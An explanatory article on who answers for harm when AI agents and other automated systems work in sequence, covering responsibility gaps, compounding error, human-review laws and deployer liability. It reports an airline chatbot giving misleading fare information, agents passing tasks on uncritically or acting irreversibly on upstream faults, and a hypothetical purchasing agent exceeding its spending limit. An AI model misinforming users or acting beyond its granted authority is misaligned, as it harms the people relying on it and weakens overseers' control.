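# The daisy-chain problem: who answers when automated systems are linked in sequence

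## What a chain of automated systems is and how responsibility gets lost in it

The daisy-chain problem is the question of who must answer for a result when automated systems work in sequence, each using the previous system's output as its input. Such a sequence is a chain, and each system in it, together with the organisation that runs it, is a link. A chain can refuse someone a loan or send a patient the wrong drug without any person looking at the case and deciding it, even though every link did its own narrow job reasonably well.

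A commentary in Observer describes a hypothetical chain in medicine, which it estimates is still a few years away. A patient shares her health records with her doctor's system, where an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over several steps by using tools or other systems) helps with the diagnosis. A second agent writes the prescription. The pharmacy's agent checks it and dispenses the medicine, and a drone delivers it, but the medicine is wrong. At best, each company has a log of what its own system did but no record of the handovers, and whoever the patient can see gets the blame.

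### Three kinds of chain

The word "chain" covers three arrangements that go wrong in different ways.

In an algorithmic supply chain, several companies each contribute part of what looks to the user like a single system. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, trace this to the way developers now assemble much of their software from components, including AI models, that other firms run on their own servers and rent out. A university that buys exam-proctoring software may be using Amazon's facial recognition under another name. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, sort the parties by their position in the chain. One company trains the model, one or more others adapt it to a particular use, and a firm such as a bank puts it to work. The last party is the recipient, who is affected by the result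 but had no part in producing it. The EU's AI Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it its deployer.

In a decision chain, separate organisations each reach a conclusion that the next one takes as given. For example, a credit agency computes a score, and a bank's software refuses a loan because of it. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video system in which one service detects a face, another identifies the person, and a third records the person's presence and raises an alert. The intermediate outputs in such a chain are already findings about a person. The credit score would be a judgement on the applicant even if the bank's software never ran, whereas a rented component in a supply chain may produce output that means nothing by itself.

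A delegation chain forms as it runs. Delegation means handing a task, with authority to act, from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes it from merely splitting up work, because the delegator also assigns responsibility for the outcome. The paper warns that agents pass tasks on too readily, since current systems comply with nearly any request that does not trigger a safety filter. When agent A hands a task to B, and B hands part of it to C, a small misreading of what the person wanted can pass down the chain, with each agent acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor".

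*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, gives the example of a logistics agent that must book cargo space within a fee ceiling. The logistics agent hands the search to a broker agent, which hands the booking to a carrier's agent. The venue then performs as agreed, so no counterparty has failed. If the result is still not what the customer asked for, the fault lies in how the agents passed the task along, and it could belong to the agent that first delegated the task, the one that executed it, or one in between that re-routed it.

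The prescription example is most obviously a decision chain, but it could easily contain the other two kinds. The diagnosing agent probably runs on a model that the clinic's software vendor rents from a provider. If the drug is out of stock, the pharmacy's agent might ask a wholesaler's agent for a substitute. Rules written for one kind of chain would then fail to cover much of what happened. For example, a contract between the clinic and the vendor does not bind the wholesaler, and the pharmacy may never learn that the vendor exists.

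### Four questions that pass for one

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, and the answer can differ for each. Suppose the diagnosing agent mistook one condition for another. The prescribing agent then chose the standard drug for that mistaken condition, the pharmacy's agent confirmed the dose without comparing the drug with the symptoms, and the drone delivered the prescribed drug to the right address.

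In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) use a deliberately broad definition of a cause, as any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The mistaken diagnosis qualifies, and so does the drone's flight, since without it the patient would not have taken the drug that day. Because this definition covers nearly everyone in a chain, it is useful for starting an investigation but not for concluding one.

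Cobbe and colleagues use "accountability" to mean a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator. The actor gives an account of what it did, and the forum judges the account and may impose consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* argues that discussions of responsibility often turn into discussions of liability and overlook this duty to answer. A software vendor may owe the patient an explanation even if it owes her no money.

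Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it, determines who pays. Porter and colleagues treat the common-law tort of negligence as the main route for claims of this kind. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covers that kind of harm. Liability does not always require personal fault. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, and under strict product liability a manufacturer can be liable without proof of negligence.

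The last question is who should have checked. This is a question about roles, and unlike the others, it has an answer before anything goes wrong. The pharmacy's agent had the task of checking, but on Porter and colleagues' account, only the pharmacy could have had the duty. An AI system can have tasks and cause things, but it cannot have legal duties, because no legal system treats it as a person, or moral ones, because it cannot choose to act differently. An inquiry that ends with "the agent failed to check" has therefore not identified who had the duty to check.

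Porter and colleagues also work out how the answers depend on one another. An actor can be liable or morally to blame only if it was a cause, and it can be liable only if it also had a legal duty. Neither condition is enough alone. An investigator who finds the link where the error began has answered only the causal question, one of the four.

### Many hands, no hands, and a short view

Three ideas from the literature explain why chains make these questions so hard to answer.

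The oldest explanation of how responsibility gets lost is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who apply her argument to machine learning, list it as one of her four barriers to accountability. The other three are that people excuse software errors as unavoidable "bugs", that they blame the computer, and that the industry owns its products but disclaims liability for them.

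Nissenbaum was thinking mostly of teams and organisations that finish a product and then sell it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that chains make the problem worse, because each company keeps control of its own component after the product is in use. The provider can change the model, the clinic can change its inputs, and typically no one controls the whole chain. Even the set of systems involved may vary from one run to the next, since one system's output can determine which system receives the data next. They do not conclude that everyone in a chain is equally responsible. Some companies supply only background services that do not meaningfully affect the outcome, while everyone else depends on others, often the large cloud providers.

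Unlike the problem of many hands, where there are too many candidates for blame, a responsibility gap leaves nobody who qualifies for it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises the 2004 argument about learning machines from which the term comes. On this argument, a person can be held responsible for an event only if they knew about it and had control over it, but people can hardly predict or control how learning machines behave. Society must therefore either do without such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

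Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find this too narrow. Bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps of the same sort long before machines learned anything, and blame is only one of the things that can go missing. They distinguish four gaps:

- in culpability, when everyone who contributed to an avoidable harm has a legitimate excuse;
- in moral accountability, when a doctor cannot explain to a patient the reasons for her own diagnosis;
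- in public accountability, when an agency cannot explain its decisions to citizens because real discretion has moved to outside technicians;
- in active responsibility, when the engineers and managers involved never see preventing harm as their job, or lack the means or the motive to do it.

The prescription chain could open several of these at once. The clinic can truthfully say in its defense that it did not build the model, and the pharmacy can truthfully say that it did not make the diagnosis.

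Some philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) starts from resentment, indignation and the other feelings through which people hold one another to account. Anger at a car that breaks down is misplaced, and the paper argues that the same detachment is appropriate toward AI systems that act like agents. On that view, AI leaves people's ordinary ways of assigning responsibility intact. Porter and colleagues come close to this view when they insist that liability and moral responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless responsibility can disappear. The argument is persuasive against blaming the machine, but it helps much less with a chain, where the patient already assumes that some human institution is at fault and wants to know which one.

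Finding out is limited by the accountability horizon, Cobbe and colleagues' name for the point in a chain beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with. Beyond that, it may not know where data came from or where it goes. Cobbe and colleagues offer this as a general observation, not a measurement, and the horizon varies with the party and the chain. In the prescription example, the pharmacy can see the service that sent the prescription and perhaps the clinic's diagnostic system behind it, but not the company that trained the model the system uses. That company may not know that anyone uses its model to diagnose patients, since providers of rented AI rarely, if at all, check what their customers intend to do with it.

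This limited view causes problems even before any harm occurs. To assess a system's risk, someone has to know both how it was made and where it will be used. The provider knows how it was made and the deployer knows where it will be used, so often nobody knows enough. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a warning may never reach the organisation at the end of the chain. Companies keep what they know of a system's faults to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk arises only from the interaction of several parts and becomes apparent only in use. Regulators have begun to notice the problem. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review of 2026, which Reed and colleagues quote, acknowledges a potential gap between the outcomes of AI-mediated decisions and the regulator's ability to identify a responsible party.

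### How small errors add up

A chain of good links can still be a mediocre chain. Suppose that each of the four links in the prescription example is right 98% of the time, that a single error anywhere spoils the result, and that errors are independent, meaning that a failure at one link makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all four links are right is then

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁴ ≈ 92.2%.

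The diagnosis is wrong for 200 of 10,000 prescriptions. The prescribing agent gets 2% of the remaining 9,800 wrong, or 196. The pharmacy's agent gets another 192 wrong and the drone 188, for a total of about 776. About one patient in thirteen gets the wrong outcome, even though every company in the chain can truthfully report 98% accuracy.

Real links are unlikely to be independent. Two of them may rent the same model, and Cobbe and colleagues draw a representative supply chain in which one provider appears at three points. Shared errors lower the total. If all four links failed on exactly the same patients, only 200 results in 10,000 would be wrong. If half of each link's errors came from one common fault and the other half were independent, about 494 would be wrong. If no two links ever failed on the same patient, 800 would be wrong, so the textbook figure of 776 is close to the worst case.

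The lower totals are less reassuring than they look. A pharmacy agent that shares a fault with the diagnosing agent will approve the very prescriptions it should stop. The same fault also appears in every other chain that uses the component. Cobbe and colleagues note that when a facial recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, the applications that rely on it inherit the bias. The 98% may not hold in a chain either, because a statistical guarantee for a component on its own need not hold once the component is part of a larger system. For example, a company that tested its prescribing agent on correct diagnoses has learned little about how the agent handles wrong ones.

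Patients benefit when a later link corrects earlier errors. If the pharmacy's agent caught and repaired half of the wrong prescriptions that reached it, and nothing else changed, it would repair 198 of the 396 errors from the first two links. After the drone added its own errors, the total would be about 582 instead of 776. How much correction to expect has to be measured. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, put language models in sequences of three, in which a planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked from that answer, and a critic reviewed the executor's answer. Barrak recorded how often a later model turned a wrong answer into a right one, and how often it did the reverse.

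Models repaired wrong answers in 1.27% to 10.01% of cases and spoiled correct ones in 0.25% to 1.90%, depending on the model and its place in the sequence. A Claude Sonnet model working second had the highest repair rate, partly because it received poor answers to begin with. One of its three sequences began with GPT-4o, which as planner got about 40% of one set of exam questions wrong. As critic, the same Claude model repaired 3.04% and spoiled 1.90%, a net gain of 1.14 percentage points. Most of the failures that remained at the end had begun with the planner. The tests used 2024 and 2025 models on questions with known answers, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current medical system would perform. They show that an extra check, besides adding expense, can introduce new errors.

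### Who might answer for it

The arithmetic gives the number of wrong prescriptions but does not show who the final accountable party is, meaning the person or institution that must answer for them and cannot pass that duty on. There are four competing views. The first is that a human reviewer must examine the case and decide before the chain acts, and that this reviewer is responsible for the outcome. The second is that the deployer must answer for whatever the chain produces, because it chose to use the chain. The third is that the provider is responsible, because it built the system and is best placed to repair it. The fourth is that all of them share responsibility, according to what each knew and could control.

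## The view that a human must decide before the chain acts

On this view, every chain that can seriously affect someone needs a review point where the case waits until a person has looked at it and decided. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight of a running system as the most consequential kind. An operator who sees a wrong prescription before it takes effect can still help the patient, whereas a test before launch or an audit a year later comes too early or too late to do so.

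### Why a person, and why beforehand

The most familiar argument is that data are incomplete. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software analyzes an employee's timecards and reports chronic absenteeism. A person then checks the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave. The software's count was correct, but it gave the employer no grounds for discipline.

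Better-connected software could have found the leave record, though, so the argument is stronger for facts that nobody has recorded. For example, a patient might mention to a pharmacist that she stopped taking another medicine last week. Facts can also change while a chain is running. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it.

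A person can also answer for the decision afterwards. A log may show what the prescribing agent received and produced, but a person can explain why they didn't phone the clinic and be disciplined for failing to. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only where there is meaningful human control. That supports review, but it also implies that if an organisation names a reviewer and withholds control, the reviewer can be blamed for the decision without being meaningfully responsible for it.

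People can also refuse, and Tomašev and colleagues warned that current agents seldom do. A pharmacist, for example, can withhold a drug because something about the case seems odd, before working out what is wrong.

Someone who hears complaints after the chain acts could still consider a missing fact, explain the decision and reverse it. But some acts cannot be reversed. Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, described in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* (April 2026) how downstream agents may treat an upstream fault as fact and take an irreversible action before any human reviews the full chain. The case for requiring a human decision beforehand is therefore strong for giving a drug or firing a missile. It is weaker for refusing a loan, because the bank can reconsider the following week, although the applicant may lose the house in the meantime.

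### Where the review point could go

In the earlier calculation, each of the four links in the prescription chain was right 98% of the time, and 776 of 10,000 prescriptions went wrong. Suppose that human reviewers fix every error they can see. This assumption is generous, but it shows how much depends on where in the chain they review.

With a reviewer at every link, people would check the diagnosis, the choice of drug, the dispensing and the delivery. They would correct every error counted in the calculation, but 10,000 prescriptions would take 40,000 reviews. They could still miss a fault in a handover. For example, the doctor who confirms the diagnosis may know that the patient has weak kidneys, but the person who confirms the drug may never be told.

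A single reviewer at the last link, just before the drone leaves, needs to do only 10,000 reviews. This person sees the prescription, the package and the address, and so can catch the pharmacy's mistakes and a delivery planned to the wrong house. The reviewer can't detect a wrong diagnosis, because the drug matches the prescription, so all 396 errors from the diagnosing and prescribing agents get through. A reviewer placed earlier, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, would correct those errors, but the pharmacy's agent and the drone would then spoil another 396 prescriptions. To catch more errors than either, a reviewer at the last link would also need to see the symptoms and the diagnosis.

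Another rule requires human review before the irreversible step. In this chain, that step is the patient swallowing the drug, which happens outside the chain, so the review has to come while the pharmacy can still hold the package back. In a chain of booking agents, the irreversible step might come in the middle, when one agent pays a non-refundable deposit. The rule works well for harmful acts but poorly for harmful omissions. If the diagnosing agent misses an illness, nobody writes a prescription and no drone waits for clearance, so the reviewer never sees the case and the illness goes untreated.

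An organisation could also require human review only when the stakes are above a threshold. Artzt and deVadoss want review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about jobs, housing, healthcare, finance and public benefits. If the threshold covers all of healthcare, a human must review every prescription. A narrower one, such as opioids and drugs for small children, would spare the reviewer most routine cases, but it relies on the chain to classify each case correctly. If an agent mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, it will order an antacid, and no human will review the order because antacids fall below the threshold. According to the EDPS, Britain's healthcare regulator raised concerns in 2018 about Babylon Health's AI symptom checker, which had failed to detect serious conditions, including heart attacks.

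Having a person review only flagged cases makes the safeguard depend even more on the machines. It would catch a visible conflict, such as a penicillin prescription for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over the cases they cannot handle. Systems often cannot detect the limits of their own competence, and even one that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers have built in a way to pass the case to a person. Mistakes made with high confidence are not flagged, especially when the checking agent has the same faults as the diagnosing agent.

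Review on appeal brings in the affected person, who knows best what the data left out. It would help the patient whom the diagnosing agent wrongly sent away, if she still felt ill and knew whom to ask. The patient given the wrong drug would get a review only after her first dose, and only if she noticed the mistake. An appeal meets the demand for a prior human decision only if the chain waits for the outcome before acting.

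A chain can have human review at more than one of these places. The prescription chain should probably have at least two reviews, one by a clinician who sees the patient before the prescription is sent and one by a pharmacist who can see the clinician's reasons before the drug is dispensed. That would mean 20,000 reviews in the example, and whether they would be worth the cost depends on how many errors the reviewers catch.

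### The right to intervene and the means to use it

An organisation can put a person at any of these points without changing anything. Artzt and deVadoss therefore propose a stricter definition of review. Under it, whoever is responsible must know enough about the case and have the power and time, in practice, to stop or correct the action before it does any harm.

Suppose the pharmacist has a cancel button. This bare right to intervene lets the pharmacy say truthfully that a human can stop any prescription, but the review works only if the pharmacist also has enough information, authority and time. If the screen shows only the drug, the dose and the patient's name, the pharmacist cannot tell which prescriptions to stop. If cancelling requires a manager's signature, the pharmacist lacks the authority to stop them. If the drone leaves twenty seconds after the order appears, the pharmacist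 has no time to review it.

The EDPS describes a case in which an external advisory group had no authority to change how an algorithm was applied. The British exam regulator Ofqual, which had set up the group, used the algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, look instead at what a person's answer can do to the result. They borrow a model from the theory of computation, in which a program pauses at certain points and asks an outside source, here a human, for an answer. A pause counts as a "real query" if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. An order to halt with no output at all does not count. This yields three main arrangements:

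- in trivial monitoring there are no real queries, and the human can only let the machine finish or stop it;
- in endpoint action there is exactly one, at the end, and the human's answer becomes the output;
- in involved interaction there are several, and the machine continues its work from each answer.

If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver's role is trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver's choice is an endpoint action. If the planner and driver work out the timing, stops and type of route together, that is involved interaction. A fixed set of questions could in principle always be replaced by one long menu at the end, but twenty yes-or-no questions distinguish 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, more than any driver could choose from.

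By this classification, the pharmacist with a cancel button is only a trivial monitor, even with full information, authority and time. Yet the pharmacist passes Artzt and deVadoss's test, because the power to stop an action is enough. Chiodo and colleagues call stopping a crucial safety role, and a person can fill it without being able to do the machine's job, because they only have to recognise an error. But a cancelled prescription leaves a sick patient without medicine, so in healthcare the power to correct matters more than the test's wording suggests.

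Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, partly because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But they also find that the arrangements that make a result easier to explain make it harder to attribute responsibility for it, which is awkward for anyone who wants the reviewer to be finally accountable. A pharmacist who shaped a prescription through a dozen exchanges with an agent has had far more influence on it than one who pressed "approve", but it is much harder to say which of the resulting mistakes are the pharmacist's.

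The test also leaves out the reviewer's character. Chiodo and colleagues cite an account of effective oversight by Sterz and others, in which a reviewer needs not only understanding and power but also intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight and the self-control to act on their own judgement. A pharmacist who meets the test may still approve whatever appears on the screen.

### What existing mandates require

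Legislators have written rules for particular systems and decisions, and the rules fix on different links.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not include time, although support could cover it.

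For most high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but not that anyone approve each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example from video. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the Act allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. In the video chain that Cobbe and colleagues described, this rule would require a review between the service that identifies the person and the one that raises the alert.

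None of these duties applies yet. The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review reported the Omnibus in force on 27 July. Chiodo and colleagues argue that Article 14 and the GDPR's Article 22, on solely automated decisions, take a simplistic view of human involvement that ignores the differences between the arrangements their paper describes.

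California's SB 1120 is narrower and much stricter. It covers a health insurer's decision that care is not medically necessary, and has applied since 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on that ground. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make the determination, and they must review the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The ban on software does not mention approvals, although the next sentence of the law reserves determinations of medical necessity in general to clinicians.

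SB 1120 does well on the information and authority parts of Artzt and deVadoss's test, since it lists what the reviewer must consider and gives nobody else the power to deny. It does less about time, because it sets no minimum for how long the clinician spends on the file. It only limits how long the insurer can take, generally to five business days for decisions before or during treatment and 72 hours in urgent cases. A written denial to the patient's doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number. These rules also apply when the insurer works through another company that uses the software.

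In the prescription chain, SB 1120 would matter only if an insurer refused to pay for the drug. A newer Californian law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. It would therefore apply to the diagnosing and prescribing agents if a clinic ran them.

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which focuses on discipline and dismissal. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the statute. An employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system for either decision. If it relies "primarily" on such a system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer concludes is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive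 a notice stating that a human reviewed the decision and giving a human contact, who need not be the reviewer. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

The threshold is uncertain. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* says the statute does not define "primarily relies" and predicts that employers and workers will litigate its meaning. The law is also narrower than the version the governor vetoed in 2025, which would have covered virtually all employment decisions, including hiring, evaluations and job assignments, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The enacted law protects a worker at the end of a chain of automated evaluations but does not require review of the earlier evaluations.

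The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced a principle but no treaty so far. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), states that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about such weapons.

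The draft defines these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention in those tasks, so people must exercise judgement earlier rather than approve each strike. People within a responsible chain of command assess the legal obligations and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and either someone must be able to deactivate it in time or it must be able to disable itself. The requirement for a human decision therefore applies to the commander who sets the limits, and any action within them can go ahead without review.

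How much control this requires remains in dispute. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In a UN transcript, the Greek delegate accepted a new wording, "control and human judgment", though Greece preferred the original. In another UN transcript, Turkey said that, in its view, such phrases do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The chair of a later UN meeting noted that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus in early September 2026. In November, states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

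### When the evidence comes from another machine

Each of these mandates requires a person to oversee a system or review its output. They give that person much less guidance on what to do when the evidence for the output came from another automated system in the chain.

SB 947 shows the difficulty most clearly. A delivery company might use one system to score drivers' braking from their phone sensors, and a second to combine that score with attendance records and recommend dismissing a driver. The statute allows the reviewer to corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output", which includes the braking score. Read literally, this would let a manager confirm the recommendation by looking up the score, without asking whether the phone had been sliding around on the dashboard.

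The statute presents other evidence as an alternative, although PYMNTS describes the law as requiring evidence such as performance reviews. A performance review might not help if the supervisor wrote it while the braking score was on the screen, and an employer who relied on such a check would be taking a risk. Once a worker shows in court that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system. A judge might decide that repeating a score does not corroborate it.

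A reviewer sees two systems agree whether the second corroborates the first's answer or only repeats it, but the difference can be large. If each system gives a wrong answer 2% of the time and they err independently, both will be wrong in 4 of 10,000 cases, compared with 200 if one just passes on the other's answer.

A physician reviewing a denial under SB 1120 faces the same problem. The statute requires her to read the medical history and the treating provider's recommendation, but an agent at the clinic may have written the diagnosis, and another may have summarised the file. If the diagnosis is wrong, she may reasonably conclude that the treatment does not suit the patient's condition. The patient's doctor can phone her and get an honest explanation, but she can trace the decision back only to the record.

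Article 14 applies to each system separately. A lender's staff may be able to oversee its credit software thoroughly even though a transcription tool, which is not high-risk by itself, has recorded the applicant's income incorrectly. Similarly, a separate program that only recommends targets to an officer would seem to fall outside the weapons draft's definition because the officer intervenes, even if the officer knows nothing about the target beyond the program's output. The EDPS observes that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. It recommends that deployers treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

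Artzt and deVadoss's test could close much of this gap if "information" includes where the evidence came from. A pharmacist would then need to know which system made the diagnosis, from what symptoms, and whether any person had examined the patient. Pharmacists usually cannot find this out themselves. The clinic would have to send the information with every prescription, or put its own reviewer at a stage where someone can still question the patient. The pharmacist can arrange neither, and seldom decides how many minutes each case gets or whether a refusal will stand. The organisations that set up the chain make those decisions, so Artzt and deVadoss want the law to focus more on who delegated authority to the system than on whether a human is in the loop.

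## The view that the organisation using the chain answers for it

The party that delegates authority to a system is most obviously the deployer, which put it to work. On this view, the deployer must answer for the result even if none of its employees looked at the case.

### Why the deployer

The clinic in the prescription example chose to let an agent diagnose its patients. It could have left diagnosis to its doctors, bought a different agent, or kept the agent to minor complaints. It profits from whatever it saves on doctors' time, while the patient, who had no say in the choice, bears the risk. She can also find the clinic, because she knows where she was treated, whereas the company that trained the model lies beyond her accountability horizon.

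Incentives also favour this view over the demand for human review. If the clinic had to answer only for diagnoses that a doctor had approved, it could cut its liability by removing the doctor. If it could satisfy the law by appointing a reviewer, it could hire someone to approve diagnoses without checking them. A clinic that pays for a wrong diagnosis whether or not a doctor reviewed it gains from neither move, but has a reason to employ reviewers where they prevent enough harm to justify their wages.

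People disagree about how strict this duty should be. In *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, published in The Business Times, a senior executive at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, warns against making companies pay regardless of fault. A firm that tested its agent thoroughly would then be as liable as one that did not, and the incentive to test would disappear.

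That seems wrong for most harms, because a careful firm causes fewer of them. Suppose the clinic diagnoses 10,000 patients a year, gets 2% of them wrong and pays $5,000 for each mistake. It owes $1 million a year. Better testing that halves the error rate would save it $500,000, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on the testing. The warning is more plausible when the party that pays cannot change the error rate, as may be true of a clinic that rents a model it cannot retrain.

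### The airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a chatbot on the airline's website. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate and should "kindly do so within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied on 17 November. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

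Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Later accounts, including The Business Times's, attribute the phrase to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. He called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

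Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, so the airline was not liable for every false statement its chatbot made. Besides the usual elements of negligence, the customer must show that the statement was untrue or misleading and that it was reasonable to rely on it. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

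For chains, the most useful part of the decision is that Rivers did not need to know whether the airline or an outside vendor had built the chatbot. He could not have said which, because Air Canada provided no information about the chatbot's nature. It also did not matter that a human had been involved. Moffatt had phoned the airline the same day, and an employee had quoted a fare of about $380 each way, apparently without mentioning the rule on late applications.

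The decision has limits as a precedent. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, calls it an incremental development of earlier law on companies' liability for their pre-programmed tools. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. A company that put a suitable clause in evidence might do better.

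Moffatt also dealt with only one company, which sold the tickets and ran the website. In the prescription chain, the clinic deploys one agent and the pharmacy another, and no organisation uses the whole chain. The rule that the deployer answers therefore applies to both, and each can blame the other's part of the chain.

### When a program's act counts as its user's

Lawyers can draw on two sets of rules, one old and one new, to decide which organisation an automated act should be attributed to. The old one is agency law, which covers situations where one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. According to an article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, US courts are likely to ask whether the company that deployed an AI agent authorised the agent's actions. The article sets out three ways to show that the company did.

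Suppose the pharmacy lets its purchasing agent spend up to $500 per order, and the agent orders $5,000 worth of a substitute drug from a wholesaler. Actual authority depends on what the pharmacy communicated to its agent. The $500 setting gives express authority only for orders up to that amount, but if the pharmacy had repeatedly let $5,000 orders through, the wholesaler could argue that the agent had implied authority for this one. Apparent authority depends on what the pharmacy led the wholesaler to believe. If the pharmacy introduced the agent as its buyer and never mentioned a limit, the wholesaler could reasonably assume there was none. Ratification happens afterwards, if the pharmacy discovers the order and knowingly keeps the benefit, for instance by selling the drugs.

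If none of the three applies, the pharmacy can argue that the order was not its own. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by a US law firm, points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, rules out that argument by classing a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Unlike an employee, an instrument has no authority to exceed, so whatever it does is its user's act. The Restatement's definition of agency supports this reading, because it requires an agent to consent to act for the principal, and a program cannot consent.

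The two approaches give the same result for an ordinary order but differ when a software agent does what its user forbade, which is when users most want to disown it. The instrument approach is simpler and better for outsiders, who cannot inspect another company's settings. It also allows agency law to apply between the companies in a chain. If the pharmacy hires a broker whose software places the order, the software is the broker's instrument and the broker may be the pharmacy's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that a software vendor was the agent of the employers it served.

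The newer rules are in the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the UN commission on international trade law adopted in July 2024 for states to enact if they choose. Under Article 5, a contract cannot be declared invalid solely because no human reviewed the automated steps that formed it. Article 7 determines whose act each step was. The parties can agree on a procedure for this, and if they have not, the act is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

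UNCITRAL's guide attributes an automated system's act to the person with the strongest link to it. The relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the particular operation, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. The rule is meant to cover systems that outside companies run and users can only partly control, so a pharmacy could not avoid attribution by showing that it rented its purchasing agent.

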